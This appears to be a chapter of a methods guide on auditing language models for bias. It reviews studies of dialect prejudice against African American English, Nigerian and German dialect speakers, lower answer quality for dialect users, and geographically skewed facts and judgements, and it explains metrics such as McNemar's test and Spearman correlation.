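A comparison of AAE with SAE can't show whether a model is reacting to race or to the low prestige of a nonstandard dialect, because AAE differs from SAE in both. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that added two varieties from Nigeria:

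| Variety | Associated mainly with Black speakers | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | No | High |
| Nigerian Standard English | Yes | High |
| African American English | Yes | Low |
| Nigerian Pidgin | Yes | Low |

Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties. They had ten open-weight models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, to test whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer. They measured how strongly the models associated each variety with words such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "unstable". Across more than half a million scores, they found that the models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

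Testing Nigerian Standard English helps separate prestige from race as explanations, because the dialect has high prestige and mostly Black speakers. Suppose that models rate SAE writers 4 out of 5 for reliability on average, and AAE writers 3. If writers of Nigerian Standard English also average 4, prestige is the better explanation for the gap. If they average 3, race is the better explanation, although the models could also be reacting to the writers being foreign. Short sentences in Nigerian Standard English may look much like SAE, so an auditor should check that a model can tell the two apart before treating equal scores as a sign of fairness.

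The design doesn't include a low-prestige variety associated mainly with White speakers, such as Appalachian English. Hofmann and colleagues tested that variety, and their results suggest that low prestige alone doesn't explain the stereotypes about AAE. But tests with German dialects show that models can stereotype a dialect's speakers even when those speakers don't differ in race from speakers of the standard variety.

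Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Ten models then received a dialect text by "Writer A" and the standard version by "Writer B", or the other way round, and assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. For each trait, the score is

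$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{stereotyped words given to dialect writer}}{\text{all words given to dialect writer}} + \frac{\text{opposite words given to standard writer}}{\text{all words given to standard writer}} - 1$$

For example, if a model gives the dialect writer four words for "uneducated" and one for "educated", and does the reverse for the standard writer, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated", which means that every word it gave matched the stereotype.

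The models also made decisions, such as which writer should talk to an employer hiring psychiatrists and which to one hiring farmworkers. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for decisions about education, so about 95% of those decisions followed the stereotype. The two tests gave different results for friendliness, the only positive trait that Germans tend to associate with dialect speakers. In the word test, most of the significant results linked dialect writers with unfriendliness, but in the decision test the models linked them with friendliness. An auditor using only the word test would have misjudged the models' decisions about friendliness.

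These scores aren't directly comparable with Hofmann and colleagues' results, though they look far worse. Every German test showed the model two writers together and made it choose between them, which tends to increase bias. Larger models were again more biased than smaller ones from the same family, and misspelled standard German produced less bias than dialect did for nearly every trait. Valentin Hofmann, who led the AAE study, also co-wrote the German one, which helps explain their similar methods.

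### Naming a group and only signalling it

It is tempting to conclude that tuned models behave well when a prompt names a group and badly when it only signals one. The studies don't all agree with this:

| Study | With the name | Without the name | Stronger bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Race, no writing sample | Tweet | Without |
| Kondapally and colleagues, separate ratings | Dialect and tweet | Tweet | Without, in two of three models |
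| Kondapally and colleagues, side by side | Dialect and tweet | Tweet | With, in two of three models |
| Bui and colleagues | Dialect, no writing sample | Article | With, in most comparisons |

Kondapally and colleagues present their result as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but one study named a dialect in its prompts and the other named race. Developers have worked hard to stop models from making insulting generalisations about Black people. They may have done much less about generalisations about "Alemannic German dialect", or about AAE as a way of writing. A prompt that names race can therefore produce a careful answer while one that names a dialect produces a stereotype. To test this, an auditor would need to give a model the same tweets with no label, with the dialect named, and with the writer's race named.

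In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal workings to find out why bias can persist when a prompt doesn't clearly refer to race. They compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" is related to things such as a revolver. Implicit prompts only asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

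| | Pretrained | Post-trained | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the explicit bias but increased the implicit one. Sun and colleagues suggest that the post-trained model interprets "black" as a colour unless the prompt is clearly about people, so its training against racism doesn't take effect. They tested this on a smaller Llama 3 model by copying its internal activity for "black" and "white" from a prompt about race into the word-pairing prompts, which reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model to interpret the two words as racial terms reduced biased pairings to 42.4%, below the 50% expected by chance. It also reduced explicit bias, but some versions of the fine-tuned model failed to answer more often.

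If the model really does treat "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with "guilty" because black symbolises evil or death, and not because of a belief about Black people. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever caused it.

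They did not test dialect, but their explanation might also apply to it, since an AAE tweet can signal race without using any racial term. If the explanation is right, telling a model the writer's race should reduce its bias against AAE. In Sap and colleagues' trial, the same information made human annotators less likely to call AAE tweets offensive.

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, studied models that reason in writing before they answer. They counted the reasoning tokens that the models used to process pairings that did or didn't match a stereotype. o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 used more tokens when a pairing went against the stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite for race and gender. Lee and Lai link this reversal to safety mechanisms that make the model reason for longer about sensitive topics. This suggests that safety training can affect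 both how a model processes a stereotype and its final answer, but the number of tokens doesn't measure whether the answer was fair.

Longer reasoning may not remove the associations. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave word-association tests to ten models and found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly change the amount of bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a reduction in some cases. Jia and colleagues also found that models with stronger associations made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. Word associations can therefore help warn of discriminatory decisions, but the friendliness results in the German study show why auditors should also test decisions directly.

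### Accents and faces

Models that accept recorded speech can respond to accents, which a transcript would hide. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models with recordings of people who had different first languages. In one collection, with 24 speakers, accent affected answers most when the models gave advice (an average of 8.25 on the paper's bias index) and least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). A company that tested only candidate reviews could therefore miss a larger bias in the same model's advice.

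Models ranked similarly from least to most biased in a second collection of recordings, with a correlation of 0.76, which makes it less likely that a few unusual voices caused the result. Still, each accent was recorded by different people, who may also have differed in pitch, speed or recording quality. Lambert avoided this problem by having each bilingual speaker record both versions.

The same approach can test whether a speaker's face changes the judgment. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired identical recordings of native speakers with pictures of different people and had models rate how well each person spoke. Since the sound was the same, any difference in the ratings must have come from the picture. They found different patterns for English and Korean, so a model that passes this test in one language may fail it in another.

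### Imperfect pairs

Orji told Dalhousie News that any difference in the models' responses "has to come from the dialect and nothing else". This is true only if the sentences in each group have the same meaning and tone, which is hard to achieve.

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, published all 15 of the pairs they used in a small repeat of the AAE study, which makes the difficulty easy to see:

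| SAE wording | AAE wording | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "am exhausted" | "be tired as hell" | The AAE version adds a mild swear word, and "be" makes the tiredness habitual |
| "doing what I can" | "doin what I can" | Both full sentences contain "ain't", and only one letter differs |
| "figuring things out" | "figurin things out" | Speakers of many dialects drop the *g* |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose three adjectives from a list of six to describe each writer. It chose "lazy" for 3 of the SAE writers and 10 of the AAE writers, and "intelligent" for 14 of the SAE writers and 7 of the AAE writers. The gap is large, but some of it could come from swearing or casual spelling, and 15 pairs are too few to separate those effects from the effect of dialect.

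The 2,019 pairs that Hofmann's and Kondapally's teams used may have similar problems. Crowd workers wrote the SAE versions of real tweets, and people tend to tidy up casual writing when they translate it into a standard variety. Comparing the tweets with casual SAE that has the same slang, swearing and dropped letters would show how much of the difference comes from informality. Speakers of both varieties should check that the two versions in every pair mean the same thing. An auditor can also change one feature at a time, such as replacing "she is tall" with "she tall". Hofmann and colleagues' tests of single features are strong evidence that informality isn't the whole explanation, because most of those features are part of AAE grammar.

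### Tweets as a narrow sample

The two studies also share a source of tweets, so their agreement is not fully independent. An earlier team had kept only tweets to which the 2016 dialect program gave a 99.9% probability of being AAE. These tweets probably contain more dialect features than most writing by AAE speakers, and Hofmann and colleagues found that associations were stronger when there were more features. The bias may therefore be smaller in a typical job application, where most writers would use fewer features.

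The German results came from encyclopedia articles, so the problem isn't limited to tweets. The amount of bias was similar across topics, such as biography and geography. But Germans seldom write in dialect, so a Wikipedia article in Bavarian is an unusual text. When models wrote short profiles of the dialect writers, they sometimes described them as linguists, perhaps because few other people would write such an article. Emails, school essays and transcripts of job interviews would better match the decisions that employers and schools make.

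### When an inference becomes a prejudice

Some people object that these tests penalize models for reasonable guesses. Dialect does carry information about the speaker. Someone who writes in Alemannic probably comes from the south-west of the German-speaking area, and German dialects have more speakers in the countryside than in cities. A model that guesses "rural" may therefore be right more often than not, even though Bui and colleagues count that guess as a stereotype.

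This objection is much weaker for guilt or traits such as laziness. Nothing in "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" shows that the writer is lazy, and the SAE translation contains the same information about the dream. A model that convicts more AAE writers based on such texts is not making a reasonable inference from the evidence.

Job predictions are harder to assess because speakers of AAE and of German dialects earn less on average than speakers of the standard varieties, so a model that predicts a lower-paid job could match the statistics. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the prediction is for. A researcher estimating incomes needs an accurate prediction, but an employer who uses it to decide whom to interview would judge each applicant by the group's average and could help keep that average low.

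The wording of the test also affects what it measures. A pretrained model that completes "a person who says … tends to be" predicts what someone would write next, so its answer may reflect how often people insult AAE speakers online. The result is still a reason to worry about any product built on the model, but a decision task is better evidence of how the product would treat someone.

Tests that force a choice also make models guess when they would otherwise decline to judge. An auditor can add "not enough information" as an option and count how often the model chooses it for each dialect. If a model chooses it for 80% of SAE writers but only 40% of AAE writers, it is three times as likely to judge an AAE writer's character from a few lines of text, even if its judgments are equally favourable to both groups.

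## Testing whether dialect speakers get worse answers

A model that never stereotypes AAE speakers can still give them worse answers if it misinterprets their questions. Such gaps are well known in speech recognition. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) cites Koenecke and colleagues' finding that systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM had an error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. An auditor can measure the gap more directly with typed questions, because a question can have the same right answer in any dialect.

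### Scoring the same task in two varieties

The auditor gives the model each task in both Standard American English (SAE) and the dialect, and scores both answers by the same rule. The service gap is the share of right answers in SAE minus the share in the dialect. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the auditor uses the tasks where one answer is right and the other is wrong.

Suppose two models each answer 160 of 200 tasks correctly in SAE and 148 in AAE, a gap of 6 percentage points:

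| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both varieties | 146 | 124 |
| Right only in SAE | 14 | 36 |
| Right only in AAE | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong in both varieties | 38 | 16 |

Tasks with the same result in both varieties don't help to show which variety works better. If dialect made no difference, the other tasks would split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test checks whether they do. With *b* tasks right only in SAE and *c* right only in AAE, it calculates

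$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. Model A scores 12²/16 = 9.0 and Model B scores 12²/60 = 2.4, so the same 6-point gap is strong evidence of a problem in Model A and weak evidence in Model B. An auditor who treated the 160 and the 148 as results from unrelated tasks would find neither gap significant.

Model B's answers changed on 60 tasks, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which suggests that any rewording might change them. The auditor can check this by also posing each task in a second SAE wording. The dialect itself is a problem only if it reduces the number of right answers more than ordinary rewording does.

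### Three ways to get dialect prompts

| Method | Cost | Realism | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers rewrite SAE prompts | High | Highest | Tone, length and phrasing change along with the dialect |
| Software applies grammar rules | Low | Grammar and some spelling only | Odd combinations of features, no dialect vocabulary |
| A language model rewrites SAE prompts | Low | Depends on the model and its examples | Exaggerated features and stereotypes |

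In the paired tweets that Hofmann's and Kondapally's teams used, some of the differences in formality arose because the translators were instructed to correct punctuation, spell out abbreviations and remove emoticons. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found that in over 10% of these pairs the AAE tweet contained more common swear words than its SAE version, although the translators were instructed to keep swear words.

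The best-known software is Multi-VALUE, which Ziems and colleagues built from a linguists' atlas of English dialects. It applies a dialect's grammar rules to SAE text at random, using common features more often than rare ones. But the atlas lists 76 features for Appalachian English and only 32 for Chicano English. Harvey and colleagues found that many of their Chicano English prompts came out identical to the SAE originals, while some Appalachian ones had so many changes that they lost their meaning and had to be regenerated. Differences between dialects in test results may therefore partly reflect how many rules the software applied.

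Language models can write any number of test prompts in seconds, but the model writing them may have the bias the auditor wants to measure. If it exaggerates African American English (AAE), the test would also be harder than one written in real AAE.

Auditors have to check which variety their prompts represent. In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) translated questions into AAE and West African Pidgin English, and report a notable drop in accuracy for one of the varieties. In *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025) show that West African Pidgin English, which the BBC uses for news, differs in word order and vocabulary from Naija, the Nigerian Pidgin of about 120 million people. They also show that generative AI works only from the BBC's variety. A good score on one variety would therefore not show that a model serves speakers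 of the other.

### ReDial

For *One Language, Many Gaps* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues paid AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 tasks from seven existing tests. The resulting test, ReDial, covers programming, arithmetic word problems, logic, and planning, such as finding the shortest time needed to complete a set of steps. The 13 rewriters had to keep numbers, names and code unchanged but could add conversational fillers. They checked one another's work for naturalness, and people who didn't speak AAE checked that no essential information was missing.

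The table shows the average share of right answers from 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. (The paper's own summary swaps the labels for arithmetic and logic, as its detailed results show.)

| Task | SAE | AAE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 63.2% | 56.3% | 6.9 |
| Arithmetic | 76.8% | 70.6% | 6.2 |
| Logic | 62.2% | 56.4% | 5.8 |
| Planning | 30.2% | 21.2% | 9.0 |
| All | 59.7% | 52.9% | 6.8 |

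The drop was significant under McNemar's test for every model except Llama 3 8B. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, fell only from 89.2% to 86.6%.

GPT-4o had the largest overall gap, at 11.6 points, but about four fifths of it came from the planning tasks, where its accuracy fell from 78% to 31%. On the other tasks, the gap was about 3 points. Telling the model to think step by step raised its planning score in AAE to 66%, so the planning gap probably doesn't come from an inability to understand the dialect.

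Some failures may have been about format. The prompts required the final answer to go between two tags, and the rewriters turned "encode the answer" into phrases such as "wrap it up". The words "up" and "in" were among the five items that best distinguished the AAE prompts from the SAE ones. How often those five items appeared in a prompt predicted GPT-4o's losses slightly better than a list of 12 well-known AAE words did (correlations of −0.32 and −0.26). In the programming tasks, GPT-4o sometimes mistook the required function name for a general description. A program with a misnamed function fails an automatic test, but a user might still find it good. Auditors should therefore read a sample of the wrong answers before concluding that a model reasons worse in a dialect.

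Other mistakes were plainly misunderstandings. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o restate the AAE problems in standard English before solving them, but this did not close the gap. In one case, GPT-4o turned a question about the difference between two people's ages into a question about one person's age.

To test whether unfamiliar text alone could explain the gap, the researchers added typing errors to the SAE prompts until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE prompts. The larger models still did better on the misspelled SAE prompts than on the AAE ones. For nearly every model tested, Multi-VALUE's versions caused smaller drops than the human rewrites did, so audits that rely on such software may underestimate service gaps. But the human rewrites also contain fillers and looser instructions, and nobody rewrote the tasks in casual SAE for comparison, so the results don't show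 how much of the gap comes from casual phrasing rather than dialect. Other researchers have since used ReDial to look for the causes.

### Amazon's shopping assistant

Few people ask a chatbot logic problems like those in ReDial. Harvey and colleagues tested a product in use, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, with example questions that Amazon had published. They used Multi-VALUE to convert the questions into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made each version less formal in steps, removing capitals, then removing punctuation, then adding typing errors. This produced 720 prompts, which they typed into the app by hand.

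Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in SAE. In Indian and Singaporean English, it also more often asked for clarification or said it lacked information. Typing errors made its responses worse, especially when the prompt was in a dialect. When both had typing errors, prompts in Singaporean English still got significantly more wrong answers than those in SAE. Native speakers had checked Multi-VALUE's output for every dialect in the audit except Singaporean English, so some of these prompts may not have been good Singaporean English.

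Leaving out "to be" caused a large share of the failures. When a question about a product included a form of the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly 6 times out of 108. When the same question left it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly 25 times out of 36 (69%), by searching for other products. It may have treated the question as a list of search terms. The 69% is a rough estimate, because these 144 prompts probably come from only about six questions, each repeated in six varieties of English and four levels of formality. Still, the cause is specific enough for Amazon to fix, and a fix would help speakers of both African American and Singaporean English, where leaving out "to be" is common.

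The team also tried a cheaper method, building a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and instructions published online as Rufus's own. The copy and the original agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty, but two systems that rarely express uncertainty would agree most of the time anyway. The copy had no access to Amazon's products, so the team couldn't use it to test whether answers were right.

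### Disinformation filters in 50 dialects

Dialect speakers can also get worse service from software they never talk to. For example, a filter for false claims can flag their true posts or miss false ones aimed at them. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) used Multi-VALUE to convert nine collections of true and false claims into 50 English dialects, producing about 195,000 texts, and ran 16 detectors on them.

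Ten of the detectors were trained for this task. When their training data was entirely in SAE, nine of them lost 1.4 to 3.6 F1 points on dialect versions of human-written texts. Detection of AI-written disinformation barely changed. The tenth improved by 11 points, probably because its earlier training on tweets about COVID suited the dialect texts better than the news articles. The other six were small general-purpose language models with no training for the task. The best of them reached an F1 of only 78%, compared with about 97% for the top trained detectors.

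F1 combines false alarms and misses, which harm people in different ways, so a loss of 2 points can be more serious than it looks. Detectors trained only on SAE missed more of the human-written disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects. Training on dialect texts fixed the worst failure, raising the RoBERTa detector's F1 from 87% to 97%. But it also raised the average rate of false alarms, with 43 dialects now affected. Among the 31,189 errors the researchers traced to dialect, false alarms outnumbered misses by more than six to one. The detectors usually gave these errors very high confidence scores, so a platform could not catch them by sending only low-confidence cases to a person.

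Lucas and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, since real dialect writing differs from SAE in more than grammar. ReDial supports that view, but poor conversions could inflate the results. One of Lucas and colleagues' examples of a valid conversion turns "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are", which a filter might well treat as a sign of a careless or fake source. When the team checked whether the features in each text belonged to its dialect, average accuracy was 0.20 for human-written texts and 0.10 for AI-written ones. No collection of disinformation by native dialect writers exists yet, so nobody can say which effect is larger.

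### Tone

A correct answer can still be rude. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts in ten varieties of English, including Jamaican, Kenyan, Scottish, and standard American and British English, and had native speakers judge the replies. Replies to the less prestigious varieties contained more stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension. The models also tended to reply in Standard American English, whichever variety they were given. Both models are now outdated, and people had written the texts for other purposes, so users asking for help may get different replies.

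### Standard endings to AAE sentences

A preference for SAE matters more when a model finishes a user's sentence, because it changes how the user sounds. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests six open-weight models on 17,479 AAE tweets, which Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated into SAE. The researchers split both versions of each tweet into a beginning and an ending and measured how predictable the two endings were to each model. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". For all six models, the SAE ending was more predictable on average, even when the beginning was in AAE.

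A weakness of this comparison is that people wrote the AAE endings while a model wrote the SAE ones, and models may predict other models' writing more easily. The researchers also had Gemini translate the SAE versions back into AAE. If they had used those endings instead, both sides of the comparison would have been model-written.

The results were more mixed when the models had to choose the better ending. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 chose the SAE ending 60% of the time, Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63% of the time, and a DeepSeek model chose each about equally often. All six models preferred SAE most strongly in sentences with more than one negative, such as those with "ain't nobody". However, the measure adds up probabilities over the whole ending, so longer sentences could also produce larger values.

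The same models labelled the tweets as positive, negative or neutral. To separate the effect of dialect from general inconsistency, the researchers looked only at tweets where a model gave the same label to the original and to the back-translated AAE. Among these, the SAE version got a different label 13% of the time with Gemma 3 and 48% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B. A company that used such a model to sort customer feedback could reach different conclusions about equally happy customers because they write in different dialects.

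The researchers then tried to correct the preference without retraining the models. For 7,000 pairs, they recorded a model's internal activity after the AAE and the SAE version and averaged the difference, which gave a direction pointing from SAE to AAE. While the model ran, they added this direction to its activity at the four layers that influenced the preference most:

$$h' = h + \beta\, w\, \hat{v}$$

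Here *h* is the activity at a layer, *v̂* is the direction, *w* is the layer's share of the influence, and β sets the overall strength. With this technique, called steering, Phi-4 matched an AAE beginning with an AAE ending 58% of the time, up from 39%. The other models improved by similar amounts. Steering had little effect on endings after SAE beginnings or on scores in general knowledge and mathematics. Fine-tuning the models on matching endings produced about half as much improvement.

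Three native speakers also compared steered and ordinary endings for 200 AAE beginnings without knowing which was which. They found the steered ending more natural in 63% of cases and the ordinary ending more natural in 11%. They called 35% of the ordinary endings exaggerated, but only 5% of the steered ones. The speakers belonged to the research team, so outside raters should repeat the comparison.

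### Which AAE features models use

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted seven grammatical features in model-written AAE, in interviews with 272 AAE speakers, and in human-written tweets that the 2016 dialect program had picked out. The table shows how often five of the features appeared per 10,000 sentences in the human tweets and in tweets that models wrote when asked for AAE.

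| Feature | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| More than one negative ("don't never") | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Leaving out "to be" ("she tall") | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
| Habitual "be" ("he be working") | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| "Done" for a completed action ("I done lost it") | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

Each model produced a different version of the dialect. Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did and almost never used habitual "be", while GPT-4o mini did the opposite. The models also differed from people in which subjects they used with these features. In their tweets, people often used habitual "be" after "she" and "he", but none of the models did.

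The counts for the rarer features are less reliable than they look. Dunlap and McCoy report that their software was 99% accurate at detecting habitual "be" in a sample of about 500 sentences. A 1% error rate could mean 100 mistakes in 10,000 sentences, more than twice the number of times people actually used it in that many sentences. Gemma's sentences were also about a quarter shorter than people's, which explains some of its low figures.

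When imitating the interviews, all three models used habitual "be" and multiple negatives less than the real speakers did. But the prompt only told the model that it was an African American from a certain city, and didn't ask for AAE. The low counts may therefore reflect how the models portray a Black speaker talking to a researcher, rather than an inability to produce the dialect. The content of the imitations is a clearer problem. In a sample of ten per model, Dunlap and McCoy often found absent fathers, gangs, and basketball or the army as a way out, and the tone was generally more cheerful than in the real interviews.

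Sandoval and colleagues asked AAE speakers to judge the dialect instead of counting features. They gave three models the beginning of a real interview answer or tweet, along with a few examples of authentic AAE, and had 228 Black Americans rate the endings from −2 to 2. For the interviews, raters agreed more strongly that the text contained AAE features when GPT-4o mini had written it (1.18) than when a person had (0.18). They tended to disagree that the real tweets contained AAE features. People don't use dialect in every sentence, so a short extract may contain little of it, while a model asked for AAE puts some into nearly everything. A model can therefore use a particular feature too rarely and still use too much dialect overall.

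On average, raters found none of the texts mocking except Llama 3's tweets, which scored 0.14 for sounding like someone making fun of Black speech, compared with −0.79 for the real tweets.

### Whether a model should answer in the user's dialect

An assistant has to understand AAE even if it answers in SAE, so the accuracy gaps are a fault either way. Which variety it should answer in is harder to settle. If it always uses SAE, it treats SAE as the only proper variety, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research by Basoah and colleagues in which Black users found corrections of their dialect hurtful. If it answers in AAE, a user may feel that a company's software is imitating them. Dunlap and McCoy also raise the concern that companies could profit from Black speech without crediting or paying its speakers.

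Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE which dialect they wanted a language model to use in seven situations. The options were SAE, AAE, automatic matching of the user's dialect, a setting to switch between the two, or no preference. Most favoured SAE or the setting. They preferred SAE most strongly in formal situations such as email, and found automatic matching more acceptable in text messages.

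These answers complicate the test of sentence endings, which counts an AAE ending as the right match for an AAE beginning. Someone who drafts in AAE may want help putting a work email into SAE, but not a text to a friend. A model can't distinguish these cases by dialect alone. Automatic matching also requires recognising the dialect, which is hard, as the 2016 program's many false hits show.

A setting leaves the decision to the user, but it helps only the people who know it exists. The survey may also miss some of the people with the most at stake, because about three quarters of the participants had attended college. People who write SAE less often might want something different from an assistant.

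## Measuring what a model gets wrong about regions

A model may interpret a Nigerian user's English perfectly and still be wrong about Nigeria. It could give the wrong unemployment rate, score Nigerians as less honest than Danes, or leave the country out of a list of places to visit. An auditor has to test for these faults separately because a model can have one without the others. For example, it may report Nigeria's statistics correctly but never recommend the country to travelers.

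| Fault | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Ask for the same statistic for every country | Relative error against official figures |
| Unfavourable judgement | Ask for a rating of many places | Rank correlation with wealth or health |
| Missing mentions | Ask open questions and count the places named | Concentration of the names |

None of these tests shows whose opinions a model shares, which is what comparisons with national surveys measure.

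### Factual errors by country

To measure factual error, the auditor chooses statistics that an outside body publishes for nearly every country and asks the model for each figure. Countries differ enormously in size, so the error has to be relative:

$$e = \frac{|a - b|}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the official figure. If a country has 25 million people and the model answers 20 million, the error is 5/25, or 0.2. An answer that is half or double the official figure has an error of 0.5, and one that is ten times the official figure has an error of 0.9.

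Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, applied this formula to 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person. They asked each of 20 models, all now outdated, 2,225 questions. The average error was 0.32 for North American countries and 0.46 for countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The error also rose steadily as income fell, from 0.35 for high-income countries to 0.48 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the lowest errors all had high incomes, and the 15 with the highest errors all had low incomes.

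Any division of countries into groups will produce some gap by chance, so Moayeri and colleagues also sorted the countries into random groups ten times. For nearly every model, the real gaps were far larger than the random ones.

A small mistake produces a large relative error when the correct number is small. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5, while answering 14 tonnes instead of 15 gives an error of only 0.07. Poor countries tend to emit little, and emissions were among the three statistics that contributed most to the gaps. But the share of energy from renewable sources was also among the three, and it is often high in poor countries because many households burn wood. Small numbers therefore can't explain the whole difference. The gaps may also arise partly because official figures are less certain for some countries,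 so an answer could count as wrong even though it matches another organisation's estimate. Scoring the answers against a second source would show how much this matters.

The cause of the gap is unclear. Neither a country's population nor its total economic output correlated much with the error. Moayeri and colleagues suspect a lack of training data, but note that the training text probably included the World Bank's own figures, which cover every country. The 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank were no more accurate than the rest. A figure may need to appear many times in the training text before a model can reproduce it, and people cite France's population more often than Chad's.

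When a model from the company Cohere could search the web before answering, its average error fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The gap between the income groups with the most and least error fell from 0.15 to 0.02, about what random groups would produce. This result is from one model, but it suggests that much of the error comes from faulty recall.

Later tests found similar gaps with other kinds of facts. *TiEBe* (2025) has over 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions over ten years, and models were more accurate about regions with higher economic output, higher human development and more years of schooling. Accuracy fell sharply in languages with little online text, such as Amharic and Tok Pisin. The events came from Wikipedia's summaries of each year, so the test leaves out regions that have no such pages. Models are probably least accurate about those regions, in which case the test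 understates the gap. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model checked statements from richer regions such as North America more accurately than statements from the Global South.

Newer models still have trouble recalling facts from memory. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, October 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the award nominations of a particular film. No model scored above 37% without extended reasoning, and every model did worse when it also had to give details about each item on the list. Giving a model the Wikipedia page with the answer greatly raised its score.

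Those questions cover more than 60 countries, but a single total can hide a regional gap. If 80% of a test's questions concern North America, a model that scores 40% on those and 10% on the rest averages 34%, the same as a model that scores 34% everywhere. An auditor therefore needs a separate score for each region, based on enough questions to be reliable.

### Judgements about the people who live somewhere

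No official figure exists for how honest or likable a region's residents are. An auditor can instead test whether a model's ratings follow something that should be irrelevant, such as wealth or health. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same *n* places:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The difference between a place's two ranks is *d*. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. (The formula assumes no ties.)

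In this invented example, two models rate the honesty of people in five places from 0 to 9.9:

| Place | Infant deaths per 1,000 births | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 7.0 | 5.04 |
| Q | 4 | 6.5 | 5.03 |
| R | 10 | 6.0 | 5.02 |
| S | 30 | 4.0 | 5.00 |
| T | 50 | 4.5 | 5.01 |

Both models rank the places almost exactly by infant survival, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.9 for each. But Model A's ratings differ by up to three points, while Model B gives nearly the same rating everywhere. The correlation shows the direction and consistency of a bias, but not its size.

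*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by multiplying the correlation by the ratings' average distance from their mean and by the square of the share of questions the model answered. Model A scores 0.9 × 1.08, or 0.97, and Model B scores 0.01. If Model A had refused half the questions with its other results unchanged, its score would drop to 0.24.

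In one study, five models, all now outdated, rated 2,000 populated locations around the world. The models were good at ranking places by facts such as temperature and population density, so they had some information about where each location was. They also rated residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. For all five traits, every model's ratings rose with infant survival, with correlations of up to 0.70. Average bias scores varied widely between models, with 0.54 for Google's Gemini Pro and 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo.

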